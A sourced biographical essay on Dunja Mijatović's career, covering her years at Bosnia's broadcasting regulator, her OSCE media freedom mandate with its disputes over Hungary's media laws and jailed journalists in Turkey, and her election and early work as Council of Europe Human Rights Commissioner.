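# Dunja Mijatović: career from Bosnian media regulator to Council of Europe Commissioner for Human Rights

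## Education and the regulation of broadcasting in post-war Bosnia and Herzegovina, to 2010

Dunja Mijatović, born in Sarajevo in 1964, is a Bosnian specialist in media regulation and human rights. She worked at Bosnia and Herzegovina's broadcasting regulator for twelve years, then served as media freedom representative of the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE) from 2010 to 2017 and as the Council of Europe's Commissioner for Human Rights from 2018 to 2024.

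The Council of Europe and the OSCE are both easy to confuse with the European Union. The Council of Europe is a human rights organisation in Strasbourg, with 47 member states in 2018 and 46 since it excluded Russia in 2022. All its members accept the European Convention on Human Rights, and people who believe a state has violated it can take that state to the European Court of Human Rights. Member governments make the organisation's decisions in its Committee of Ministers. National parliamentarians sit in its Parliamentary Assembly, whose duties include electing the Commissioner from a shortlist that the Committee draws up. The OSCE is a security body of 57 states in Europe, Central Asia and North America. Its commitments are political, and it has no court.

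The European Union, by contrast, makes law for its own members. When *Media Regulatory Authorities and Hate Speech* (Rokša Zubčević, Bender and Vojvodić, 2017) compared the two organisations, 28 of the Council of Europe's 47 member states also belonged to the EU. Bosnia and Herzegovina did not, but it had ratified the Convention on 12 July 2002, according to its Ministry for Human Rights and Refugees.

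### Education and first posts

Most of the record of Mijatović's early career comes from the CV that her government submitted for the Commissioner's election, published by the Council of Europe (2017). A candidate's CV is written to promote the candidate, and some of the claims taken from it below have no other support.

It lists a bachelor's degree from the University of Sarajevo in 1987, without naming the subject, and an MA in European Studies, completed in 2002 at the universities of Sarajevo, Sussex and Bologna and the London School of Economics. Mijatović finished her master's thesis, "The Internet and Freedom of Expression", while working full time on radio and television, which were still the media that mattered politically in Bosnia.

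In 1994 and 1995, during the war, Mijatović held the first job listed on her CV, in the migration office of the Australian embassy in Vienna. Her group processed applications from refugees and others seeking humanitarian admission. From 1996 to 1998 she was in Sarajevo with the European Community Monitoring Mission, an observer mission that European governments had first sent to Yugoslavia in 1991. Her CV does not describe her duties there.

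### Why Bosnian broadcasting needed a regulator

Television had helped prepare for the war of 1992–1995. In August 1991 the Yugoslav army began seizing transmitters in Bosnia, starting with Mount Kozara near Banja Luka, and Serbs in northern Bosnia then received Belgrade's propaganda for six months before the first attack. De Luce (2003) recounts this history in *Assessment of USAID Media Assistance in Bosnia and Herzegovina, 1996–2002* and notes the strange absence of specific provisions on the media in the Dayton Peace Agreement, which ended the war.

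The Dayton Agreement divided the country into two entities, the Federation of Bosnia and Herzegovina and the Republika Srpska, and left media legislation to them and the Federation's ten cantons. The parties that had fought the war kept issuing broadcasting licences without consistent criteria, while state television from Serbia and Croatia illegally used Bosnian frequencies. Nearly fifteen months into the peace, the International Crisis Group's *Media in Bosnia and Herzegovina* described three separate and mutually hostile media systems. It also judged the OSCE's first attempt at supervision, a Media Experts' Commission, extremely disappointing.

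On 11 June 1998 Carlos Westendorp signed the *Decision on the establishment of the Independent Media Commission* (1998). He was the High Representative, the international official who oversees the civilian side of the Dayton agreement and can impose decisions when Bosnian politicians cannot agree. Foreigners had done much of the preparation. The Croatian news agency Hina reported that May that John Watkinson led the expert team. International experts drafted the licences after consulting Bosnian station directors, journalists and lawyers, according to the Office of the High Representative's *Independent commission will soon be established*. The commission's first director general was Krister Thelin, a Swedish judge and former deputy minister of justice.

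The Commission opened on 1 August 1998. Babic (1998) reported in *Start of Organising the Media* that the Commission intended to hand its powers to a domestic body as soon as feasible. On 2 March 2001 the High Representative merged it with the telecommunications regulator to form the Communications Regulatory Agency. Another Swede, Jerker Torngren, became chief executive, but Babic (2001) noted in *A Single Communications Regulation Agency* that Bosnian nationals would head the divisions. The High Representative imposed a communications law in October 2002, and the Bosnian parliament adopted it unchanged a year later.

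### From provisional licence to revocation

When the Commission started work, it faced close to three hundred radio and television stations, many of which had simply taken a frequency. The figure comes from *Submission by the OHR as amicus curiae to the HRC BiH* (2002), a legal brief by the Office of the High Representative in a case about a station called RTV Sveti Georgije. The case was before the Human Rights Chamber, a court that the Dayton Agreement had created for human rights complaints.

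The Commission began with licensing. In Phase One, it gave a provisional licence to every station that supplied technical information and undertook to follow the programme rules. By spring 1999, Babic (1999), in *The IMC Licensing Process is Coming to an End*, counted 267 applications from existing stations and 18 from new ones, and only two or three existing broadcasters had not applied. The Commission would not license anyone under indictment by the Yugoslav war crimes tribunal or serving one of its sentences, and applicants could not discriminate on ethnic, political or religious grounds. Phase Two, which began towards the end of 2000, was more selective, and stations had to meet strict programme, financial and technical criteria to win a long-term licence. Sveti Georgije still held a provisional licence in 2001.

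The licence came with the Broadcasting Code of Practice, which set minimum standards of decency, fairness, accuracy and non-discrimination. Separate guidelines covered the reporting of provocative statements. The High Representative's lawyers based the limits on hate speech on two United Nations treaties that oblige states to prohibit incitement to national, racial or religious hatred. Regulators also had a definition of hate speech available. Rokša Zubčević and colleagues cite a 1997 Council of Europe recommendation that covers expression which spreads, incites, promotes or justifies racial hatred, xenophobia, antisemitism or other hatred based on intolerance. They add that the European Court considers the purpose, content and context of the speech, including who is speaking and the social climate.

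Sveti Georgije broadcast the disputed programme after violent clashes in Banja Luka during a ceremony to lay the cornerstone for rebuilding the Ferhadija mosque, and this context weighed heavily against the broadcaster.

The regulator could act on a complaint or on its own monitoring. An Enforcement Panel, drawn from the Commission's governing council and including members from both entities, decided serious cases, normally without an oral hearing, but the station Sveti Georgije gave oral evidence at a hearing on 7 June 2001. Appeals went to the Agency's Council, which by then shared no members with the panel. Nobody from the station attended the appeal hearing on 27 July, and the Agency revoked its licence that day.

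Revocation was the last of nine remedies in the founding decision. The others were an apology, a warning, an order, a fine, suspension of the licence, entry into premises, seizure of equipment and closure of operations. The Commission could also call on the police and ask the NATO-led peacekeepers for help. Sanctions had to be proportionate, and the brief defends the severity in this case by citing the station's earlier violations and penalties.

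Sveti Georgije complained to the Human Rights Chamber, which asked whether the procedure had met the Convention's fair-hearing standard. The High Representative's office answered that the standard did not apply because nobody has a right to a scarce frequency, especially under a provisional licence. This argument seems to me the weaker half of the brief.

A station with no right to obtain a licence can still deserve a fair hearing before losing one. The office's fallback argument was that panel and Council members were independent because they served fixed terms and the executive could not remove them. But the High Representative had appointed all of them. In its brief, the office also conceded, to the station's benefit, that the Commission had never published its codes in the Official Gazette and that no ordinary court could yet hear a challenge to the Agency's decisions.

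The Commission acted against stations from all three communities, and some resisted. In April 1999 it ordered Kanal S, a Bosnian Serb station in Pale, off the air for inflammatory coverage of Kosovo after the station had ignored warnings. Hina's *Bosnian Serb Television Station Not Allowed to Broadcast Program* reports that the editors told viewers they would keep broadcasting until someone physically stopped them. EROTEL, which relayed Croatian state television without permission, defied a closure order of November 1999. Babic (2000), in *EROTEL TV Closed Down*, reports that the Commission disconnected its transmitters the following February, the first time it had physically enforced a closure. Hina reported that Thelin also refused a permanent licence to International, a Bosniak station, and ordered it to stop broadcasting.

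Fines became the more common tool. The Agency's largest fine up to early 2005 was 50,000 convertible marks (about €25,000), imposed on the Sarajevo station RTV Alfa after a preacher on one of its programmes called Jewish people enemies to be annihilated. Babic (2005), in *Fines for Inflammatory Reporting*, adds that Alfa's earlier violations helped increase the fine. In 2009 the Council of Ministers adopted a catalogue of violations and fines, in which 51 of the 72 articles dealt with broadcasting. The European Audiovisual Observatory noted that it was the first such document with the effect of law. The Commission had begun to punish stations more than a decade earlier.

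### Mijatović's own part

According to the CV, Mijatović joined the Commission when it was established in 1998 and was its head of programme standards and complaints until 2001. Her work involved the code and complaints, but the founding decision gave the power to punish to the Enforcement Panel and the director general. From 2001 to 2010 she was the Agency's director of broadcasting. An OSCE conference page for a *Speech by Ms. Dunja Mijatovic* gives her title as "Director of the Broadcasting Division", so she ran a division and not the Agency.

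A High Representative's decision created the Agency in March 2001, as another had created the Commission in 1998. Biographies often call Mijatović a founder of the Agency, which does not fit these dates. DW's *OSCE Representative on Freedom of the Media* presents her as "one of the founders" in 1998, and the OSCE's *Dunja Mijatović* calls her "a founder". On 12 June 1998, the day after the decision that created the Commission, the Office of the High Representative's *Independent Media Commission* (1998) announced that Bosnian experts were still being recruited. Džihana's master's thesis on these reforms, *Implementation of media policy in post-war Bosnia and Herzegovina* (2010), adds that foreigners held the Commission's key positions.

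The CV itself describes her only as "a member of the team" that built the legal and regulatory framework, which is plausible for someone who stayed from the first year to 2010. The Council of Europe's *Mijatović Dunja* does not mention a founding role.

Her role in the hate speech rules is less clear. The CV lists direct involvement in drafting and applying the country's first hate speech regulation under the Agency, from 2001, but a first code of practice had already taken effect in 1998, on the day the Commission opened. She may have worked on the fuller code published in 1999 or on later rules, but the CV does not identify the text.

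### The argument over imposed regulation

Foreign officials designed Bosnia's media regulator and appointed its decision-makers, and early assessments of the results were favourable. De Luce called the regulator perhaps the most important legacy of American media aid, and credited it with taking political manipulation out of licensing and ending inflammatory broadcasts. He wrote his study for a donor, but the Bosnian journalists he cites took the same view. *Comparative Analysis of Regulatory Media Assistance* (2013) drew a general model from Bosnia and Kosovo, consisting of an independent and legitimate regulator, rules against incendiary media, and laws that protect free speech. It says the model cannot guarantee peace but can help people make better decisions about whether to support a conflict.

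Džihana compared the Agency with the press council and the reform of public broadcasting. He found that the Agency worked best, though local actors had the least say over it, and that the reform of public broadcasting, where they had real room to bargain, largely failed. This contradicted his expectation that reforms would go better where the people affected had helped to shape them.

Three cases are weak support for a general rule, and participation was not the only difference between them. Foreign governments gave the Agency the most attention, and it could fund itself from licence fees. In 2008 it spent 7.4 million marks of a planned 8.2 million. Džihana's evidence of independence also comes largely from annual panels of media professionals, including one on which Mijatović spoke. She argued there that the Agency's decisions had survived about sixty lawsuits in five years, and that this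 proved its licensing was fair and apolitical. The court record is good evidence that the decisions were lawful, but weaker evidence about political pressure that never came before a judge.

That pressure grew as the foreigners withdrew. The Council of Ministers refused to confirm the Agency's choice of director general, who by 2010 had worked for three years without formal appointment. According to the 2009 OSCE yearbook, the organisation's media freedom representative at the time wrote to the Federation's prime minister that January about attempts to weaken the Agency's role in public broadcasting. In *International Media Assistance in Bosnia and Herzegovina*, Jusić and Ahmetašević see a wider pattern in which some reforms stopped or were reversed once donors reduced their involvement. In *Intervening in the Media Sector*, whose subtitle includes "media anarchy", Ahmetašević asks whether,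 and how far, the intervention served professional journalism and democracy.

The two sides are partly judging different things. The regulator curbed the broadcasting of incitement within a few years, but that did not show whether Bosnian politicians would tolerate an independent regulator. Their tolerance was tested only later because they had been left out of the regulator's design.

### Press council, Strasbourg and the regulators' network

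Newspapers needed no licence, so the Commission and a working group proposed self-regulation for them. The Press Council, founded in September 2000 on a British model, could seek a correction, a reply or an apology, but could not impose fines. Its first two chairs came from Britain's Press Complaints Commission. Publishers joined only in 2006, and the daily *Dnevni Avaz* left after the complaints committee agreed to consider a rival owner's complaint against it. The council had constant money problems, and Džihana reports that its three employees missed three salaries in the first half of 2010. Mijatović's CV lists her involvement in setting up the council and the first free media helpline in South East Europe, but does not describe her role in either.

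Her work in Strasbourg began before Bosnia's regulator had settled its own disputes. From 2005 to 2007 she chaired a Council of Europe expert group on protecting free speech and access to information during crises. According to her CV, two texts that the Committee of Ministers adopted on 26 September 2007 were produced under her leadership. They are listed there as resolutions, but they are a declaration and a set of guidelines, and neither is legally binding on governments.

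Under the declaration on investigative journalism, states should protect reporters' safety and promptly investigate violence against them. They should respect the confidentiality of sources, and should not use prison, disproportionate fines, searches or seizures to intimidate journalists. They should also protect both publication and the research that precedes it. The guidelines set out similar principles for wars, terrorist attacks and disasters. Authorities should let journalists move and gather information as freely as possible, should not demand their notes or recordings, and should avoid vague wording when they restrict speech. A Bosnian regulator would have known the problem of vague wording well, since so much there depended on distinguishing reporting from incitement.

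In 2007 Mijatović also became chair of the European Platform of Regulatory Authorities, a network in which broadcasting regulators compare their practice. The network had 52 member authorities, according to the CV, and had no power over them. The CV says that she was the first woman and the first person from outside the EU to chair it, and that she helped bring it into contact with its Mediterranean counterpart.

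She was chair of the platform and still the Agency's director of broadcasting when she addressed an OSCE meeting in Warsaw in October 2009. Mijatović (2009), in *Statement to OSCE Human Dimension Implementation Meeting*, said that free expression needed "regulation without censorship", and admitted that the line between the two was sometimes thin, above all in a society recovering from war. She also called for an end to criminal prosecutions for defamation, and said that new media would be the biggest future challenge for the OSCE's media freedom office, which she was running five months later. The internet, the subject of her thesis, was already a practical problem in Bosnia. Babic (2009), in *RAK and Hate Speech via the Internet*, found hate speech multiplying on Bosnian websites while the Agency still had no rules for online content.

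## Monitoring media freedom for the OSCE, 2010–2017

In March 2010 Mijatović left Bosnia's media regulator and moved to Vienna to become the OSCE's Representative on Freedom of the Media. Her new office could not fine anyone, whereas the regulator could take a station off the air. She monitored media freedom in 56 countries at first, and 57 by 2013.

### The mandate of 1997

The OSCE's Permanent Council, where the states' ambassadors meet, created the post on 5 November 1997 after an initiative by the German foreign minister, Klaus Kinkel. According to Reljić's *The OSCE Representative on Freedom of the Media*, war propaganda in the former Yugoslavia was a large part of the reason.

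The Representative observes the media in every participating state and warns early when their freedom is at risk. When a state seriously breaches its commitments, the Representative has to respond quickly by contacting the government and the other parties, establishing the facts and helping to settle the matter. Governments, journalists and campaign groups may supply information, but the Representative may not communicate with anyone who practises or condones terrorism or violence.

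Reljić described plain language as the only tool for mobilising public opinion. By Mijatović's time the office used it in several forms. It intervened more than 250 times in 2014, according to an OSCE factsheet, and issued close to 200 press releases. It also commissioned seven legal reviews that year, in which experts compare laws or bills with international standards and recommend changes. The Representative wrote to foreign ministers, visited countries, reported twice a year to the Permanent Council and sometimes worked behind the scenes. Given the number of press releases, the office seems to have worked mostly in public.

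A year into the job, Mijatović defended that choice in an interview with the Centre for Freedom of the Media (CFOM) in Sheffield, *Dunja Mijatovic is the OSCE Representative on Freedom of the Media (RFOM)* (2011). She said quiet diplomacy does not work once someone has killed or harassed a journalist. She could "name and shame", and she began with Russia, where investigators kept opening and closing murder cases without convicting anyone. An ambassador had asked her not to remind governments of their commitments so often, because their train to democracy had left long ago, and she replied that it had not got anywhere.

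Mijatović did not ask for the power to punish governments. She thought such a power would not help the OSCE, and that ministers could always strengthen the commitments with a new decision. She therefore depended on governments that minded criticism or on other institutions that could compel them, and the cases of Hungary and Turkey tested both possibilities.

### Hungary's media laws

In the summer of 2010 Hungary's new government began passing a package of media and telecommunications laws. Mijatović objected in June and July, and her office commissioned a legal review from Karol Jakubowicz, a Polish media scholar. On 7 September she announced that she had sent it to the government and asked for an urgent revision. Her letter to the foreign minister, János Martonyi, warned that the package would restrict pluralism and abolish the autonomy of public broadcasting. OSCE's *Hungarian media legislation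 severely contradicts international standards of media freedom* (2010) also reports Jakubowicz's concern that the bill extended traditional media regulation to most internet content originating in Hungary, and even to foreign content relevant to Hungarian users. The OSCE may have been the first to raise the alarm, according to Iptegrity's *MEPs briefed on web sanctions in Hungarian Media Law*.

Parliament still passed the main act that December. The Hungarian government's *Reply to the criticisms expressed by the international media* quoted Mijatović, Luxembourg's foreign minister and the newspaper *Die Welt*, and dismissed all three for making "unfledged remarks" about a law that had no official translation yet. This was hardly fair to Mijatović, whose office had been studying the drafts for months.

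The Hungarian government made a stronger case when it pointed out that ministers appoint media regulators in Britain, Sweden and Ireland, whereas Hungary's parliament elected the Media Council by a two-thirds vote, and that the courts could review the media authority's decisions. A two-thirds rule normally forces a government to bargain with the opposition, but Hungary's governing parties held two-thirds of the seats by themselves. Mijatović called the resulting bodies politically homogeneous. The comparison of appointment rules also did not address her other complaint, made to the European Parliament in January 2011, that no other European democracy let one regulator sanction broadcast, print and online content alike. The government replied that state regulation of the press was nothing new in Europe and that newspapers and websites had only a handful of obligations under the act.

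The government made its first concessions to the European Commission, in an agreement reached on 16 February 2011. Mijatović sent a new legal analysis on 28 February, and parliament voted on 7 March. The amendments limited the duty of balanced coverage to radio and television and ended fines on broadcasters established elsewhere in the European Economic Area (Sümegh 2011, *Parliament Amends Media Acts*). Publishers still had to register, but could do so up to 60 days after starting. Parliament also replaced a ban on offending groups with a ban on discrimination and incitement to hatred.

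The next day Mijatović said that the law did not reflect her recommendations. According to the OSCE (2011), she had wanted parliament to delete the balance and registration rules, clarify vague terms and leave print media to self-regulation. Her analysis had reached Budapest twelve days after the government agreed terms with the Commission, so it had little chance of changing them.

Hungary's Constitutional Court went further in December 2011. It took print media out of the law's scope from 31 May 2012, abolished the media ombudsman and ruled that journalists need not disclose a source without a court's approval, even in national security cases. It also barred the media authority from demanding editorial material without a court's permission. Mijatović had asked for some of these changes, but the judges were applying Hungary's constitution, and the overlap does not show that she influenced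 them. She welcomed the decision but protested against the Media Council's reassignment of the frequency of Klub Radio, a talk station with half a million daily listeners and a reputation for critical views (OSCE, 2011).

The ruling forced the government to legislate again, and this time it consulted Mijatović. Zoltán Kovács, the minister of state for government communication, visited Vienna in January 2012 and agreed to regular exchanges during the drafting, according to the OSCE (2012). The exchanges did not resolve her concerns, and on 23 May she wrote to the speaker of parliament, László Kövér, asking members not to adopt amendments that could harm pluralism. They adopted the package the next day.

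Mijatović credited the new text with better protection of sources, an end to certain content bans for print and online media, and limits on the media commissioner's interference in editorial decisions. But the appointment rules, very high fines, undefined terms and weak guarantees for public broadcasters had not improved since 2010. According to the OSCE's *Revised Hungarian media legislation continues to severely limit media pluralism* (2012), she also found a new problem: the law did not clearly require the Media Council to sign a contract with the winner of a frequency tender, even after a court had confirmed the result.

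Four weeks later Hungary's ambassador gave the Permanent Council a more favourable account of the changes. Boros (2012), in *Statement in Response to the Report of the Representative*, listed them and said that Mijatović had welcomed them. His list included the rules on granting broadcasting rights and on electing the Media Council's president, both of which she had criticised. The International Press Institute, a Vienna-based press freedom group, was more critical than Mijatović. Its acting deputy director, Anthony Mills, called the changes "purely cosmetic" in the institute's *EU telecommunications chief blasts amendments to Hungary's media laws*.

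Her office identified the law's faults early and kept to the same list for two years. The parts that changed were mostly those the Commission or the Constitutional Court had the power to change.

### Imprisoned journalists in Turkey

On 4 April 2011, Mijatović published a study that found 57 journalists in prison in Turkey and estimated that 700 to 1,000 ongoing trials could put more in prison. The reasons for imprisonment were not always public, so some details remained uncertain. She wrote to the foreign minister, Ahmet Davutoğlu, offering help with legal reform. According to the OSCE (2011), she argued that the state should criminalise speech only in clear cases of intentional incitement to terrorism or other violence. Ten days later, Turkey's ambassador promised that his authorities would consider her points carefully (Sarıbaş, 2011, *Statement by Permanent Representative of Turkey Ambassador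 Naci Sarıbaş*).

Davutoğlu invited her to Ankara that December. She asked for alternatives to detention before trial, such as bail, and for urgent changes to the criminal law. He assured her that the government's philosophy was to promote freedom and eliminate restrictions. Telecommunications officials showed her a new internet filtering system that customers could now choose whether to use. The OSCE (2011) noted that her office had recommended making it voluntary. This is the clearest case in either country of a government doing what she had asked, though others may have asked for it too.

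Mijatović ended the trip at Silivri prison, where she met Nedim Şener and Ahmet Şık, journalists accused by prosecutors of belonging to Ergenekon, an alleged organisation. Both were free by her next count, the OSCE announced, but the number of journalists in prison had risen to 95 by April 2012. Prosecutors relied mostly on two articles of the Anti-Terror Law and on Article 314 of the Criminal Code, which covers membership of an armed organisation. Mijatović knew of only seven journalists recently released pending trial, according to the OSCE (2012).

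Ambassador Tacan İldem told the Permanent Council in November 2012 that Turkey "highly appreciates" Mijatović's work (İldem, 2012, *Statement by Ambassador Tacan İldem, Permanent Representative of Turkey*). The Turkish Justice Ministry exchanged information with her office, which added the ministry's remarks to the table of prisoners. By July 2015 the journalist Erol Önderoğlu, who carried out that year's study, found 21 people in prison.

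Mijatović welcomed the lower number but gave the reforms little credit. In the statement the OSCE (2015) issued with the study, she said that courts could still imprison people for journalism and that most of the recent legal changes had further narrowed the right to express critical ideas. Charges of insulting public officials had also become a threat to reporters and social media users.

Turkey again jailed many journalists after the failed coup of July 2016. According to the OSCE, the authorities had reportedly closed more than 125 media outlets and detained 120 journalists within months. Mijatović told DW at the OSCE's meeting in Hamburg that the situation was "terrifying" and that people were afraid to express their views. Police arrested Şık again on 30 December. Early in 2017 Mijatović still spoke of more than 100 journalists imprisoned since the coup attempt (OSCE, 2017). These later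 figures are only roughly comparable with the earlier ones because they come from running reports rather than a study.

After five years of accurate lists, the OSCE states could see which laws put journalists in prison and that Turkey had not repealed them, but neither Mijatović nor the Permanent Council could force Turkey to do so.

### The internet, propaganda and counter-terrorism

In her first report to the Permanent Council in 2010, Mijatović stressed the threats of criminal defamation and internet control. She also raised the imprisonment of two Azerbaijani bloggers, Adnan Hajizada and Emin Milli, according to the International Press Institute's *New OSCE representative on Freedom of the Media releases first regular report*. She held that the rights that protect speech offline also apply online. In 2012 her office published the first survey of internet laws across the OSCE region, and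 it later produced guidebooks on social media and on self-regulation by online media. She also argued for an open internet in press articles such as "It's Time for a Magna Carta for the Web", which is listed in the CV that the Council of Europe published.

Alongside open access, Mijatović made the online abuse of female journalists a theme of her office from about 2015. Attackers were singling these journalists out, often with threats of rape. The title of her article for a Georgetown University journal, "A Threat to Free Speech: The Online Abuse of Female Journalists", classes the abuse with censorship rather than with the opinions that free speech protects. The factsheet on her office lists such harassment under violence against journalists.

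Propaganda was a harder issue for Mijatović because she had worked for a Bosnian regulator that punished stations for incitement. The issue returned with the conflict in Ukraine, where propaganda for war and hatred was adding to the dangers reporters already faced. In March 2014 she wrote an article for the Russian newspaper *Vedomosti* whose title translates as "More, not less, information is what is needed in troubled times". She still accepted some limits on speech, as her office counted fighting deliberate and violent hate speech among its tasks. But the OSCE could not revoke broadcasting licences, and a government that bans a neighbour's broadcasts as propaganda is in a different position from an independent regulator applying a published code.

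By 2016 she regarded security as one of the greatest threats to free speech. In an interview with Whyatt (2016), *If I Have Helped Journalists, I Have Achieved My Goal*, she accepted that governments have a right to fight terrorism and need effective, proportionate laws to do it, but she objected to their using those laws to take down critical content and jail journalists on fabricated charges. Growing surveillance also made it harder for reporters to protect their sources. She added that complete security was probably unattainable, which weakens the case for further restrictions in its name.

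Algorithms came into this work only at the very end. The office's factsheet lists threats such as internet laws and blanket surveillance but not algorithms, and the 2016 interview doesn't mention them either. The Turkish system of 2011 was a filter, but the dispute was over whether the state could impose it on users. OSCE's *Joint Declaration on Freedom of Expression and "Fake News", Disinformation and Propaganda* (2017) was adopted in Vienna on 3 March 2017, a week before she left. Its preamble expresses concern about online intermediaries that restrict content through algorithms or recognition-based removal systems without transparency or minimum due process. The declaration is weak evidence of a personal priority, because it was a joint text and this was one concern among several. It does show that her office had encountered automated removal as a free speech problem before she went to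 Strasbourg.

### Why the second term lasted four years

Most of her recognition from outside the OSCE came late in her term. In 2015 she received the Médaille Charlemagne and a Press Emblem Campaign award for her work on Ukraine. She received an Austrian state decoration in 2017, by which time the OSCE was struggling to replace her.

The Ministerial Council, made up of the states' foreign ministers, appoints the Representative for three years and may renew the appointment once. It decides by consensus, so any state can block a candidate. Russia had used this power against the first Representative, the German politician Freimut Duve. Newspapers reported that it agreed to only a six-month extension in late 2000 because it was annoyed by his criticism of its conduct in Chechnya. Mijatović, by contrast, won the agreement of all 57 states for a second term on 7 March 2013, according to the OSCE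 (2013).

Her second term expired on 10 March 2016 with no successor. States had nominated nine candidates, seven of them from the European Union, and Russia rejected every one, according to statements that the EU and Canada attached to the OSCE's *Decision No. 1/16* (2016). Canada added that consensus had seemed to be forming around one of the nine. The EU said that it had heard no credible explanation, and Russia's attached statement contains none. As an exceptional measure, the ministers extended Mijatović's mandate to 10 March 2017, which the OSCE (2016) announced on 23 March 2016.

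Russia joined that decision but called for "effective and impartial work in accordance with the current mandate", which sounds like a reproach. Switzerland complained about repeated attempts to delegitimise the Representative's work. But hostility to Mijatović herself cannot be the whole explanation, because by refusing nine other people Russia kept her in office, even though she had been criticising it over murdered journalists since at least 2011.

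The states remained deadlocked over a successor during the extra year. In February 2017, with a month left, eight press freedom organisations wrote to the Permanent Council that the states had still not announced one. They noted that the office had never been vacant since it began work (International Press Institute, *OSCE urged to name media freedom representative*, 2017).

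## Commissioner for Human Rights, 2018–2024

Mijatović left Vienna in March 2017, and that October her government nominated her for Council of Europe Commissioner for Human Rights. The Commissioner deals with all the rights in the organisation's treaties, not only media freedom, but like the OSCE's Representative, cannot force a government to do anything.

### What the Commissioner can do

Meeting in Budapest on 7 May 1999, the Committee of Ministers created the office of Commissioner. Resolution (99) 50 of the Council of Europe (1999), the founding text, makes the Commissioner an independent, non-judicial institution. The Commissioner looks for shortcomings in the law and practice of member states, advises governments and supports national ombudsmen, the officials who handle complaints against public authorities. The Commissioner may contact governments directly and issue recommendations,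 opinions and reports, and must submit an annual report to the Committee and the Parliamentary Assembly.

Member states must make the Commissioner's travel and contacts easier and supply information in good time, but the resolution does not oblige them to follow the Commissioner's advice. The Commissioner may not take up individual complaints, which the European Court of Human Rights handles.

The Commissioner can also intervene in the Court's cases, a power the resolution does not mention. The Council of Europe's *Third Party Intervention* (2020), a brief that Mijatović submitted in three cases against Croatia, relies on Article 36(3) of the European Convention. That article lets the Commissioner submit written comments and take part in hearings without being a party. This is the closest the office comes to binding anyone, because the judges may accept its argument in a judgment that the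 state must carry out.

The Commissioner serves a non-renewable six-year term. Governments control the shortlist, but the Assembly elects the Commissioner by majority vote, so no single government can veto a candidate as Russia had done at the OSCE.

### The election of January 2018

Seven people stood for the post of Commissioner. After a vote in November 2017, the Committee of Ministers sent three names to the Assembly, in alphabetical order to avoid showing a preference, according to the Council of Europe. Mijatović was on the list with Goran Klemenčič and Pierre-Yves Le Borgn'. Klemenčič was Slovenia's justice minister and had sat on the Council's committee against torture. Le Borgn' was a former French deputy who had been a member of the Assembly from 2012 to 2017 and had reported to it on how states carry out the Court's judgments.

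The Assembly's Sub-Committee on Human Rights interviewed each of them for thirty minutes in Paris on 12 December. It found all three fully qualified and ranked Le Borgn' first, Mijatović second and Klemenčič third. The Council of Europe published this ranking and noted that a large majority had favoured Le Borgn'. He had the advantage of being a recent colleague, though his experience with the Court's judgments was also directly relevant to the job.

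In the first round, on 23 January 2018, Le Borgn' received 105 votes, Mijatović 76 and Klemenčič 67. Nobody had more than half, and the Council of Europe announced that a relative majority would be enough in the next day's vote. Klemenčič then wrote to the Assembly asking his supporters to vote for Mijatović. The Slovenia Times' *Klemenčič withdraws from CoE Human Rights Commissioner race* reports his reasons: it was time for a Commissioner from further south in Europe, he shared her values, and she would be the first woman in the post. He denied opposing Le Borgn', the French candidate.

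On 24 January Mijatović won with 107 votes, against 103 for Le Borgn' and 19 for Klemenčič. If three of her voters had chosen Le Borgn' instead, he would have won. She received about 47% of the 229 votes, which the Parliamentary Assembly's announcement, *Dunja Mijatović elected Council of Europe Commissioner for Human Rights*, calls a relative majority. She had gained 31 votes overnight, while Le Borgn' had lost two. The totals don't identify the members who switched, but she could hardly have won without some of Klemenčič's earlier supporters.

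### What Mijatović promised

The Eastern Partnership Civil Society Forum (EaP CSF) brings together groups from the European Union's eastern neighbours. Because the December interviews were private, the forum sent the Council of Europe candidates seven questions and published the replies from Mijatović and Le Borgn' two weeks before the vote.

Mijatović summed up success in one word, "implementation". She argued that the treaties and resolutions already existed but governments lacked the political will to apply them. She would speak out on large-scale violations and use quiet diplomacy in particularly sensitive cases, sometimes combining the two. She also wrote that she had used silent diplomacy successfully for years at the OSCE. This does not quite match her record there, since she had defended naming and shaming and worked mostly in public.

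Le Borgn' preferred one-on-one talks with the authorities and would have avoided any punitive tone. He promised specifically to intervene before the Court to protect human rights defenders, while Mijatović spoke more generally of using all the tools at her disposal. Her promise was also harder to keep, because a Commissioner can recommend a change in the law and follow up on it, but it is up to governments, parliaments and courts to implement it.

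### The first year

Mijatović took office on 1 April 2018. For the nine months to December, her *Annual Activity Report 2018* (Mijatović, 2019) lists five country visits, three country reports, seven Human Rights Comments (short public articles on a single theme) and written observations in three Court cases. The topics that came up most often were migration, women's rights, the rights of people with disabilities, and the protection of human rights defenders and journalists.

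Much of this work was undramatic. In Albania she visited a kindergarten, a special school and a children's home, and urged the government to move about 700 children out of state institutions while ensuring that all of them remained protected. She also asked for a procedure to settle the status of some 4,900 people, many of them Roma, who were reportedly stateless or at risk of statelessness. In Estonia she looked at the gender pay gap and poverty in old age, and recommended more openness about salaries and a higher minimum level of social support. Such visits gave her access to ministers and places that she would not have gained by issuing press releases from Strasbourg.

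Mijatović was blunter about the general picture when she presented the report on 8 April, telling the Assembly that compliance with human rights had declined sharply across Europe (Mijatović, 2019, *Presentation of the Annual activity report 2018*). She was most worried that governments and parliaments were leaving agreed standards to follow a nationalist course, in deeds as well as words. She added that she had grown up in a country that no longer existed, mainly because of nationalism.

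A year into Mijatović's term, most national authorities had let her see the places and people she asked for, as the 1999 resolution provided. "Is that enough? No," she said, and asked parliamentarians and governments to take her recommendations more seriously and implement them.

Mijatović continued to work on women's rights. In December 2020, she and Helena Dalli, the EU's equality commissioner, wrote an article defending the Council of Europe's convention on violence against women, which 34 European countries had ratified. The EU had signed it but could not ratify it because its members disagreed. The two commissioners promised to rebut claims that the convention did anything other than protect people from violence. An online archive that includes humanrightsdefenders.blog's *Changing of the guard at European Commissioner for Human Rights* (2024) reproduces the article.

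### Rescue in the Mediterranean

Migration became the largest part of her work as Commissioner. On 18 June 2019 she published "Lives saved. Rights protected", a recommendation to all member states about people crossing the Mediterranean. It contains 35 recommendations, according to the Council of Europe's *Commissioner published recommendation on migration in the Mediterranean* (2019). She called on states to provide more ships for search and rescue, stop giving instructions that led to rescued people being landed in Libya, and suspend any cooperation with Libya that contributed to abuse. She also called on them to stop harassing and prosecuting the non-governmental organisations (NGOs) that ran rescue ships, and to open more safe and legal routes to Europe.

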